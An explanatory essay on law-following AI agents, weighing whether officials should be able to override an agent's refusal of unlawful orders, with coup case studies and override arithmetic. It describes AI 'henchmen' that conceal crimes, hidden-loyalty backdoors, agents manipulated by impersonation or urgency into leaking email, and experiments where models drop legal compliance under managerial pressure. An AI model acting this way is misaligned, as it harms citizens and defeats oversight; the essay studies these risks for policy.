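# Principal overrides and the safety case for law-following AI

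## What is law-following AI, and what would it mean for a principal to override it?

Law-following AI (LFAI) is a law and AI policy proposal that AI agents should be built to refuse unlawful orders. The term also refers to an agent built this way. The proposal's supporters care most about agents that do government work, because anyone trying to abuse or seize power has so far needed other people to carry out the orders, and some of those people refuse. A legislature that made such agents compulsory would have to decide whether to allow overrides, which let an official get past a refusal, for instance by vouching that the order is lawful or by taking responsibility for it. Overrides might defeat the proposal's purpose, but without them agents might block a good deal of lawful work.

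### The agent, its principal and the henchman

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the fullest statement of the idea in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). They define an AI agent as a system that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. They doubt that a statute should use such a demanding definition, because a system that could do most, but not all, of those tasks would raise most of the same problems. A very loose definition would also cover the many existing systems that are only slightly agentic. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a later report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, including many of the same people, describes the definition as illustrative only.

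The rest of the vocabulary comes from agency law, the law about people who act on behalf of others. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the agent acts on. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for the principal's benefit and as the principal instructs. For simplicity, the article assumes one human principal per agent, though it acknowledges that real arrangements will often have several.

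A law-following agent is loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law. As O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe it, the agent refuses both unlawful orders and unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, if told to find out what a rival firm charges, it would not break into the rival's server to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which starts from agency law and looks at how developers train their models, arrives at much the same rule, that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where the action would violate the law.

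O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with what they call an AI henchman, which is also loyal but considers the law only for the harm that breaking it could do to its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who scrupulously obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the load at risk. A henchman will therefore follow the law much of the time, and will decline to commit a tort that investigators could easily trace back to its principal. The two kinds of agent may be hard to tell apart until breaking the law would benefit the principal and nobody is likely to notice. The article adds that a henchman might conceal a crime even from its own principal, so that the principal can truthfully deny knowing of it.

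Existing law puts duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so it is unclear what an agent would have to do to break the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the Law-Grounding Problem and compares telling AI agents to follow the law with telling cows to. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislatures to solve it by making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. In the meantime, they treat an agent as violating the law if a human who did the same thing would likely be violating it. That test is good enough for asking what an override does.

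### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal for law-following AI prioritizes the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, though it has no settled list. It does not require perfect obedience to every law. On this view, it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking.

They think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents stand in for human officials or otherwise exercise government power. There they favour *ex ante* rules, which apply before an agent acts. For example, a government agency could deploy an agent only after the agent reached a minimum score on a law-following test. They are uncertain how much to require of private firms in advance, and they see a larger role there for *ex post* measures, such as liability after harm occurs.

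Then there is the matter of rigour. When may an agent do something that it predicts may be unlawful? O'Keefe and colleagues answer that "never" is probably wrong, at least for some laws. It can be hard to predict how a law applies to a given set of facts, and some disobedience is probably necessary if legal systems are to develop at all. They seem to have become more cautious about this while revising. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) states that law-following agents should be permitted to run some legal risk; in the published version the authors are merely open to the possibility. (A margin of this kind might do some of the work of an override, without anyone having to issue one.)

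How the agent should reach its legal view is also an open question. It could rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict what a court would decide, but this would help little with the many rules binding the executive branch that never reach a court. The prediction would also need limits, so that the agent doesn't treat an act as lawful just because the president would pardon whoever did it.

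All of this affects how much an override matters, because an override changes what the agent does only when it would otherwise refuse. An agent that must follow only a few core laws and tolerates some doubt about legality will seldom refuse, while one that strictly applies every statute will refuse often, and its users will want a way around the refusals.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues present law-following AI as an alternative to "value-alignment", in which developers give an agent moral constraints that its principal cannot override. They do not say so explicitly when making the comparison, but the natural reading is that a principal could not override legal constraints either.

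### Four kinds of override

An override is any act that, under the agent's mandate, obliges it to proceed when it would otherwise have refused. An official who secretly replaces the agent with a henchman has broken the mandate rather than issued an override. Overrides can differ in who issues them, what the agent has to accept, and how much it still decides for itself.

| Override | Who speaks | What the agent must accept | What it still judges |
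|---|---|---|---|
| Factual attestation | The principal, in a formal statement of facts that would make the act lawful | The facts | Whether the law allows the act, given those facts |
| Legal attestation | The principal, or a lawyer who answers to the principal, in a formal statement that the act is lawful | The legal conclusion | Whether the act in hand is the one that the statement describes |
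| Responsibility override | The principal, who commands the agent to proceed and accepts legal responsibility | The command | Whether the act is lawful, though its answer changes nothing |
| Outside authorization | Someone whom the principal does not control, such as a court | The legal effect of a valid permission | Whether the permission is genuine and covers the act |

Suppose an official at a tax agency tells an AI agent to open a citizen's email account and read the messages. Suppose also that the law forbids this without the citizen's consent or a judge's warrant (a simplified version of US law). The agent finds neither on file and refuses.

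The official replies that the citizen has consented, and signs a statement to that effect. Under a rule of factual attestation, the agent must now accept that the citizen consented, even if it doubts this, but it doesn't have to accept anything else. If the statement mentions only messages from March, the agent should still refuse to read the ones from January, and if a statute requires a warrant regardless of consent, it should refuse altogether. Suppose the file also holds a letter from the citizen, dated yesterday, refusing access. A mandate with this rule could either make the attestation conclusive, so that the agent must disregard the letter, or let good contrary evidence defeat the attestation.

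Human subordinates also depend on facts from their superiors. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who forges a physician's note telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner goes without it. They use the case to show how redress disappears when an AI agent takes the warden's place. It also shows that one false statement of fact can be enough to make people who have no wish to break the law do something unlawful. A formal attestation doesn't remove this dependence, but it records who vouched for the facts.

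Now suppose that the official says nothing about consent and formally attests that the search is lawful. The agent has to accept that conclusion, possibly without ever learning the reasons, even if it has read the statute and concluded the opposite. It can check little beyond whether it is opening the account that the official described. Much would therefore depend on who may attest. The official who wants the mailbox open is the least reassuring choice. A department's general counsel or the attorney general is at least a different person, though one who works for the same government.

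American law may already contain something close to this. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, though in practice the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually exercise this power. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, without answering, whether Congress would intrude on that power by requiring AI agents that sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation. If so, constitutional law could bring legal attestation into a mandate that has no clause for it.

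An official who says "Proceed on my responsibility" asserts neither consent nor lawfulness. The agent may still judge the search unlawful, and may record that judgment in its log, but it opens the mailbox anyway. This is the furthest of the four from the definition of law-following AI, because the agent does exactly what its designers meant it to refuse. The official offers to answer for the act afterwards, but that doesn't make the act lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point about a president who orders the assassination of a political rival. Even if the president is immune from prosecution for the order, they write, the order is unlawful and a soldier would have a duty to disobey it. By the same reasoning, the search of the mailbox stays unlawful whoever accepts responsibility for it. The agent then differs little from a henchman, except that it objected first and a record of the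 objection may survive.

If the official produces a warrant, arguably no override takes place. The rule against reading the citizen's mail already has an authorized-conduct exception, which allows an otherwise forbidden act once a specified authority has permitted it. An agent that opens the mailbox under a valid warrant is therefore following the law, and the mandate would need no special clause to let it do so. The agent can still check whether the warrant is genuine, whether it names this account and whether it has expired. The bar on unlawful means also still applies, so a warrant for one mailbox does not permit the agent to break into the provider's other systems to reach it.

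In practice these categories overlap. An agent that cannot check the warrant with the court has only the official's word that a judge signed it, which is a factual attestation. "She consented" is partly a legal claim, since consent given under threat usually does not count. A clause that let the official attest to *valid* consent would therefore let the official decide part of the legal question. The clause could avoid this by asking for the citizen's words and the date instead. It is also not always clear who counts as an outsider, which is a problem for the assumption of a single principal. The agency's general counsel answers to the head of the agency but not to a junior official, so the counsel's signature might count as independent permission for the junior official's order, but as little more than the principal's own word for an order from the head.

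### The nearest existing texts

These four are design options. A short search, mostly of US federal texts, found no mandate, bill, model law or published draft that includes any of them as a rule about what an AI agent must accept from its principal. Such a rule may exist elsewhere.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, has proposed a contract clause that pushes in the other direction. It released the draft on 6 March 2026 and took comments until 3 April, according to Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), the government may use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system must not refuse requests based on the vendor's discretionary policies. A refusal because the law forbids the act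 is not obviously a discretionary policy, so a law-following agent might comply with the clause. But GSA did not define a lawful purpose, and commentators in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* asked what happens if the contractor disagrees about what is lawful. If the government's view prevails, the clause would work rather like a standing legal attestation that no official has to sign.

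Several bills on military AI contain waivers, which look more like overrides. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, or to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The Secretary of Defense could waive only the last of these bans, personally and for up to a year at a time. The Secretary would have to certify in writing to the congressional defense committees that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result its commander did not intend. The second certification is in effect a factual attestation that somebody could check. The surveillance ban, the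 closest of the three to the mailbox example, has no waiver.

Other drafters have set different conditions. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Secretary only to determine that an imminent threat to national security requires a waiver, and then to tell Congress within five days. Senator Gillibrand's office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) describes advance requirements for nuclear, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber uses. A senior defense official must approve the system in writing after a legal review, and Congress must have 15 days' notice. The text that a Senate committee approved largely follows a different bill, from Senators Reed and Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

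The waivers in the Slotkin bill and the House amendment lift a ban on the department. Neither text includes rules on what an AI agent should accept. A law-following agent would presumably treat a valid waiver like a warrant, as permission that makes the act lawful, but the waiver comes from the head of the department that wants to use the system.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for an override. One of their sample duties would make it a violation to knowingly possess an AI agent that is not law following, subject to exceptions, which they mark only with an ellipsis. A legislature could write its override there. It could also write the override into the definition of "law following" that evaluators use to test agents before deployment, and an agent with the override built in would then pass.

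## Why is refusal supposed to prevent abuses of power?

What an override costs depends on what the refusals would have achieved. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law-following agents would help to prevent abuses of government power, including outright seizures of it. Their argument, the safety rationale, comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious abuses of government power need the cooperation of many people.
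2. Some of those people refuse unlawful orders or drag their feet, and this sometimes stops the abuse.
3. AI agents could take over the work of those people.
4. AI agents do not fear punishment, which is one of the main reasons why people refuse.
5. Liability after the fact is a weak check on governments, and weakest on someone who has already seized power.
6. So agents that do government work should refuse unlawful orders by design.

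The argument concerns an elected head of state who wants to become a dictator. He needs the military, the police, the other security forces and the bureaucracy, whose members may refuse to go along. Workers outside government can also make a coup less profitable by resisting it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point about soldiers who disobey illegal orders during a dispute with the Pentagon. Smaller abuses work the same way, since an official who wants to punish an opponent with a tax audit usually needs an auditor.

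### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 people, and each of them independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the plan needs 10 people, the chance rises to about 60%. So anything that reduces the number of people needed helps the plotter a great deal, even if those who remain are no more obedient.

This calculation assumes that a single refusal ruins the plan, which is often wrong. On average five of the hundred will refuse, and a plotter who expects this can recruit extra people. If the plan can still work with up to nine refusals, it goes ahead about 97% of the time.

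It also assumes that people decide independently. Soldiers in one unit hear the same briefing, watch each other and share a commander. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they all believe a cover story, such as that terrorists have taken the parliament, and nobody refuses. Otherwise each soldier independently refuses with probability 6.25%, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9375¹⁰⁰, or about 20%. That is more than thirty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the cover story works. If all hundred always decided alike, the chance would be 95%.

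Copies of an AI model are probably closer to this last case than any army is. A hundred copies that receive the same order and background information will mostly respond in the same way, so the outcome depends on one design instead of a hundred separate decisions. All of them comply if the model is a henchman, but if it is reliably law-following, all of them refuse, which is better protection than a hundred people would give.

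### What soldiers have done with such orders

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. The plotters planned to storm the building with a force led by the KGB's Alpha unit, but Alpha's officers balked, several military commanders held back, and the assault never took place. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops. Much of the evidence about Alpha comes from its own officers, who had good reason to stress their reluctance once the coup had failed, but the plotters did have troops nearby and did not manage to use them.

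The South Korean case is better documented. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that his superior had ordered him to drag legislators out of the building, and that he had told the troops following him to wait short of a bridge on the way. Other soldiers broke windows and got inside. But 190 legislators still assembled and voted unanimously to end martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the legislators had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

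Most of the soldiers in Seoul resisted passively, without refusing any orders. They went where their commanders sent them but did the job slowly, and a few hours of delay were enough. An AI agent that either refuses or complies has no equivalent to this slow compliance. If it mistakes an unlawful order for a lawful one, it will presumably carry it out at full speed.

Refusal did not stop the Chinese army in 1989. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused in May to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, the 38th went in, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of civilians. A military court later sentenced Xu to five years in prison. He held a far more senior post than Colonel Cho, but the Chinese leadership had two weeks to find someone else, while Yoon had one night.

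These cases show that premise 2 can hold, though not how often. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 coup attempts, of which about half succeeded. They did not separate failures caused by refusal from other failures. They also counted only attempts to unseat a sitting leader, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a head of state who is already in office.

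### If people mostly obey

A sceptic could reply that people usually do as they are told, so replacing them with obedient machines would change little. The best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). An experimenter told each of 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Twenty-six of them (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. In a later variation, the subject had only a subsidiary task while someone else administered the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Government offices contain many more of these subsidiary jobs than jobs that involve inflicting harm directly.

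But these figures don't contradict the arithmetic above, which already assumed that 95% of people obey. Even in the variation with the subsidiary task, 7.5% of subjects refused. If a hundred people refused independently at that rate, all of them would obey only 0.04% of the time. High average obedience is therefore a weak objection by itself, but it has force when the plotter can replace people who refuse, as happened to Xu, or when everybody believes the same story.

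There is also some evidence that refusals spread. In another of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow subjects refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real subjects then continued to the maximum. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), describes military coups as coordination games, in which most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. On that account a few refusals can suffice if they are visible and come early, because they change what everyone else expects. (Milgram's laboratory is a long way from a barracks, and later critics have argued that many of his subjects suspected the shocks were fake.)

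An AI agent's refusal may not have this effect. Officers in Moscow could learn that others were holding back, but an agent that declines a secret order in a private session gives other people a reason to hesitate only if they can see the record.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate premises 3 and 4 with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing a reelection campaign to Senator Stephens, but polls better against Stephens's running mate. The military has many AI advisors, and some can pass the president's orders straight down the chain of command, a feature meant for a crisis in which she cannot reach the secretary of defense. She secretly uses one of them to order "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents for sensitive cyber operations, to assassinate Stephens. The agents work out his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus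 and steer it off the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. To avoid discovery, they route their messages through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hackers.

In this story, nobody has to cooperate anymore. Human officers still work throughout the chain of command, but the order doesn't go through any of them. The same design might also prevent punishment afterward, because investigators would first have to discover that the attack came from the president's own agents.

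Agents could carry out the killing in the example entirely by computer, but dragging legislators out of a building would still take people or robots. Premise 3 therefore holds first for surveillance, cyber operations, investigations and office work, and only later, if at all, for soldiers in the street. This delay offers limited reassurance, because O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government agents might operate drones and even issue commands to human soldiers and police. An agent that controls what soldiers know could supply the cover story from the arithmetic above.

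Premise 4 needs some care. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, write that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment, and that agents trained for loyalty might "fear" disloyalty more than anything the legal system could do to them. They give the everyday example of a tax agency whose agents pick political opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision that a court could review. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI henchman would have no selfish reason to betray its principal for a plea bargain, and that its principal might be able to erase its memory.

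But people don't obey the law only out of fear. O'Keefe and colleagues use a contrast from legal philosophy between the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", who cares about the law only as a prediction of what will happen to him, and the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", from which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. A henchman resembles the bad man, except that it worries about what will happen to its principal rather than to itself. Developers have no obvious way to make an agent fear prison, but they may be able to make it behave as if it accepted the rules, and some already publish rules that tell their models to obey the law. An agent without fear therefore needn't obey every order, because its behaviour depends on its training. Premise 4 matters because, if that training fails or was never attempted, there is no threat of punishment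 to restrain the agent instead.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, develops the same worry in more detail. It argues that heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies might one day stage a coup with very little human help, even in an established democracy. The report identifies three sources of risk. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on, and a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks like weapons development, strategy and hacking.

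Law-following design most directly addresses the first of these. It is a weaker answer to hidden loyalties, because an agent that secretly serves one person may pass every test of whether it follows the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing advanced systems more widely, and buying AI for critical government functions from several independent providers. Using several providers makes sense because obedience can be correlated across AI systems. If a plot needs systems that five developers trained separately, the plotter again has to get past several refusals that may be partly independent.

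One could also keep AI agents out of sensitive government work altogether, which would make premise 3 false. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when this would be right, but they give reasons to doubt that it would be. Citizens would lose the benefits of better administration, foreign rivals might not impose the same limit, and the government may need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones.

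### Why punishment afterwards is a weak check

The legal system usually responds to an official who breaks the law by punishing the official or making somebody pay. On 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court limited when a US president can be punished. It ruled six to three that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority and none for unofficial acts, as Just Security reported. For other official acts, out to the "outer perimeter" of the president's responsibility, Lawfare explains that the Court found at least a presumption of immunity, which prosecutors would have to overcome.

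In her dissent in *Trump v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2024) argued that the majority's reasoning would protect a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Commentators dispute that reading. O'Keefe and colleagues, who took their story from her dissent, reply that the reading need not be right to be dangerous, since a president who finds it plausible might be confident enough to give the order.

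The ruling is about who can go to prison, not what a president may lawfully do. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), an essay, argues that the ruling appears to leave intact the limits on the sources of presidential power that the Court set out in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. If that is right, an agent that checks whether an order is lawful should refuse as often as it would have before 2024, while one that checks only whether its principal will get into trouble should refuse less often.

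The Court did not give immunity to the president's subordinates either. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal sanctions for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". This connects premises 4 and 5. Punishment after the fact works largely by deterring the people who receive the orders. If AI agents replace those people, punishment has to deter the principal, who may be the person in government best protected from it.

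Pardons weaken the check even for human subordinates. A US president can pardon any federal crime, including offences under military law, but not crimes under state law. The president can grant a pardon before anyone brings charges, and so can promise one when giving the order. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, when his supporters tried to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. People considering something similar may now reasonably expect their side to protect them if it wins.

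Civil suits have gaps too. Victims can sue state officials under a federal statute, Section 1983, but immunities protect many officials, especially federal ones. When officials lose, their employers usually pay. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that police officers paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases in 44 large US jurisdictions.

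Indemnification can also help victims get compensated. In the story of the prison warden's forged note to the pharmacist, the prisoner goes without his medicine and suffers permanent damage to his eyesight before his lawyer can act. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that the state itself is immune from suit. The prisoner can still sue the warden under Section 1983, and he will probably get his money because the state will probably cover what the warden owes.

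Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The prisoner can't sue the agent because it isn't a "person". Since the agent owes nothing, the state has nothing to indemnify. The pharmacist acted on a false document and isn't liable either, so nobody compensates the prisoner.

This story supports premise 5 less strongly than it first appears to. The AI warden acts on its own initiative. If a human official had ordered it to forge the note, the prisoner could presumably sue that official. A legislature could also close the gap by making the state liable for whatever its agents do, without imposing any requirements on how the agents are designed. But no payment would restore the prisoner's sight. More basically, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that public servants should refuse illegal orders, rather than break the law and accept the legal sanctions. They point out that courts prefer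 to remedy constitutional violations with injunctions, which order the government to stop.

All of these remedies also depend on independent courts and prosecutors still being there afterwards. A successful usurper can replace the judges or change the law. Chile's military government decreed an amnesty in 1978 that covered most crimes committed since its 1973 coup, and Chilean courts generally applied it for about two decades. South Korean prosecutors could charge Yoon with insurrection because he had lost, but even failure doesn't guarantee punishment. Russia's parliament amnestied the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt less than three years later.

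### From the premises to built-in refusal

O'Keefe and colleagues call their alternative "regulation by design", adapting the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that the way things are built can constrain people as effectively as the threat of a penalty. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers whether or not the police are watching. They argue that the law already treats corporations and governments this way. It grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately cause their company to break the law violate their duties to it. Convicted felons generally can't join the FBI or the armed forces, and usually can't get a security clearance. On this view, an AI agent that hasn't been shown to follow the law should be ineligible for the same kinds of work.

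The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the five premises. They show that something has to replace the people who used to refuse, but keeping humans at a few critical points or buying agents from several suppliers could also fill that role. Built-in refusal has the advantage of working before the harm occurs, and it doesn't depend on who controls the courts later. But it works only if the agent can recognize an unlawful order and its principal can't switch the refusal off. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the second problem themselves when they ask how anyone could be sure that a system has no hidden backdoor, such as a secret phrase that overrides its legal constraints.

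## How could an override undo that protection?

An override clause would be a backdoor of this kind, except that it would be public and legal. Refusals matter most when the person giving the order means to abuse power. If that person can lift the refusal, the agent's design doesn't restrain the people it was meant to stop, even though it still restrains everyone else.

The objection applies even if most officials are honest. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is a deliberate abuse, and that honest officials never misuse their overrides. The clause would then be misused for at most one order in 10,000, but that is the order the protection was meant to stop. Having to sign a form is a small additional obstacle for an official who has already decided to break the law, so President Palmer, in the story about the campaign bus, would sign it.

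### Which premises each override removes

No override changes premises 3 and 4. AI agents would still take over the work of people who might have refused, and the agents still wouldn't fear punishment. An override damages the other three premises, in ways that depend on its design.

Under premise 2, some of the people a plot depends on refuse, and this sometimes stops it. Built-in refusal was supposed to give agents the same power. A responsibility override takes that power away, because an agent can still object but its objection never stops anything. The only remaining check is the principal's promise to answer for the act later, which is weak according to premise 5. Anyone who accepts premise 5 therefore can't offer this override as a substitute for refusal, at least not where the principal is a head of state.

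Legal attestation has the same effect if the principal can sign it. If a lawyer has to sign, attestation mainly removes premise 1, that serious abuses need many people. A plot that needed a hundred people to cooperate now needs only the principal and one lawyer, whom the principal may have chosen. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, as in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that nobody refuses rises from 0.6% to 95%.

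Factual attestation removes premise 2 only for orders whose lawfulness depends on something the principal is allowed to assert. An agent that has to believe the citizen consented will open the mailbox. No claim about consent would make it lawful to steer Senator Stephens's bus off a bridge, though a claim that the bus was carrying a bomb towards a crowd might. Much therefore depends on which facts the clause covers. It also matters whether the attestation is conclusive, meaning that the agent must accept it whatever the evidence. Plotters can already lie to human subordinates and to agents, so an attestation that good contrary evidence can defeat gives them little new power, whereas a conclusive one works even on an agent that has proof of the lie.

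Outside authorization leaves all five premises in place if the outsider is independent, because the plot again needs the cooperation of someone who might refuse. If the principal can dismiss the outsider at will, outside authorization is much closer to legal attestation.

### When a false statement costs almost nothing

An official who is thinking of signing a false attestation can compare what the lie would gain with what it would risk. Call the gain G and the extra penalty for the lie F. Let s be the chance that the plan succeeds and puts the official out of reach of the courts, and q the chance of punishment if it doesn't. The threat of punishment deters a purely self-interested official only if

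(1 − s) × q × F > G.

A clerk might want to read a neighbour's email. Success wouldn't protect the clerk from prosecution, so s is zero. US federal law punishes knowingly false statements in government matters with up to five years in prison. If q is 30% and a court would impose the full five years, the clerk would risk an expected year and a half in prison to satisfy some curiosity, which most clerks wouldn't do.

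For a head of state trying to stay in power illegally, every term on the left shrinks. Going by Powell and Thyne's count of coup attempts, s might be around 50%. Immunity or a pardon lowers q. F is only the *extra* penalty for lying, which is close to nothing for somebody who already faces life in prison for the plot. Even with the full five years for F and 20% for q, the expected penalty is six months in prison, which is small compared with the benefit of running the country.

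False legal statements carry even less risk for an official than false factual ones. A letter or a witness can disprove "She consented on 3 March", but "This search is lawful" is an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to show that the official didn't hold it.

### One signature, many agents

Identical copies of a law-following model all refuse illegal orders together, but an override that applies to their shared system releases every copy at once. By contrast, a general who offers to take responsibility for an illegal order still has to get each unit to act, and some units may delay.

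Suppose a plan requires 1,000 unlawful mailbox searches. If 20 officials each have to sign for 50 of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 36% chance that all of them sign. If one official can sign for all 1,000 searches, the chance is 95%. If the principal can sign personally, it is 100%. The agents are the same in all three cases. (A refusal by one of the 20 would stop only 50 searches, but it would also mean that somebody who disapproved knew about the plan.)

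An unauthorized person can also use a legitimate override. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that current agents cannot reliably verify who is instructing them, because they process all text in the same way, whether it comes from the principal or a stranger. The paper describes cases that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026. In one, someone obtained administrator access just by using a false display name in a new chat channel. In another, an impersonator got an agent to send hate speech to its owner's contacts. Better identity checks could fix much of this problem. Until then, more people may be able to use an override than the legislature intended.

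### How exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long experience with overrides. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that medical care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis, clinicians' access to a patient's record matters more than its privacy. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the normal rules to open records, and log their actions so that someone can check them.

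Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital records system of this type. They concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives rounded figures for what is probably the same study. Staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of the system's users did so.

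The exception that became routine was "actualization", not emergency access. According to *My Notes*, an unsigned summary of the paper on a University of Waterloo website, emergency access was too rare to analyse, probably because few people had the power to use it. A very large share of the staff could use actualization if they gave a reason. They wrote only 8% of the reasons themselves and picked the rest from a list. Rostad and Edsberg suggested that normal access should cover some of the listed reasons, and that fewer people should be able to use actualization.

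Much of this use may have been ordinary medical work that the rules did not anticipate. An exception can therefore become routine without anyone intending to abuse it, which weakens a mandate that relies on auditors to catch abuses. Suppose officials sign 10,000 attestations a year, ten of them false, and an auditor has time to examine 200. A random sample of that size has about an 18% chance of including at least one false attestation. If officials signed only 200 a year, the auditor could read them all.

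The hospital logs also give supporters of overrides some evidence for their view. The same system had one exception that was used rarely and another that was used routinely, and the first seems to have stayed rare because few people could use it. Government offices may differ from hospitals. A nurse with a patient waiting usually has a better reason to click through a warning than a tax official does, but an official with a backlog of refused orders might click just as quickly.

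### Do today's agents give way to authority?

An override clause assumes that an agent will keep refusing unless it receives a valid override. Recent experiments suggest that many agents stop refusing in response to much less.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models each play a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat. The assistant chose one of five vendors for an order of toner cartridges. Two vendors held an environmental certificate. The cheaper of these charged $5,200 and took a week to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified vendor charged $2,800 and took two days. A note from the legal department told the assistant about a state environmental regulation. The researchers varied the note's wording and the pressure on the assistant, ran each condition 25 times, and counted either certified vendor as a lawful choice.

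When the note included the regulation's requirement to use certified vendors but no penalties, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the difference in price. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while nine of the other models stayed at 84% or above. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini returned to 100%. This looks a lot like the reasoning of an AI henchman. A principal who expects a pardon may not need to override an agent like that, because mentioning the pardon could be enough.

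A manager's instructions had a broader effect. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to choose any vendor, compliance was zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy that put cost first left five models at 4% or lower whatever the fine. But the manager's permission doesn't fully explain those zeros. In this part of the experiment, the note said only that the state had enacted a regulation "covering purchases over $1k", not what the regulation required. Some models seldom complied with this version even without a manager. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified vendor 8% of the time when the fine was small.

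The researchers also had a simulated employee argue with the assistant. One of the employee's lines, "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call", is close to an informal responsibility override. With the vaguer note and a small fine, GPT-OSS-120B still complied with the regulation 67% of the time after this line, and Qwen 3.5 Flash 12%. An urgent deadline reduced compliance more than any claim of authority did, leaving every model at 9% or lower. A standing instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asked brought Qwen back up to 100%, but none of the other eleven models got above 45%.

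This is especially worrying for emergency overrides, because anyone who wants to abuse one will claim there is an emergency. Cheong and colleagues cite a similar failure, again from Shapira and colleagues, in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

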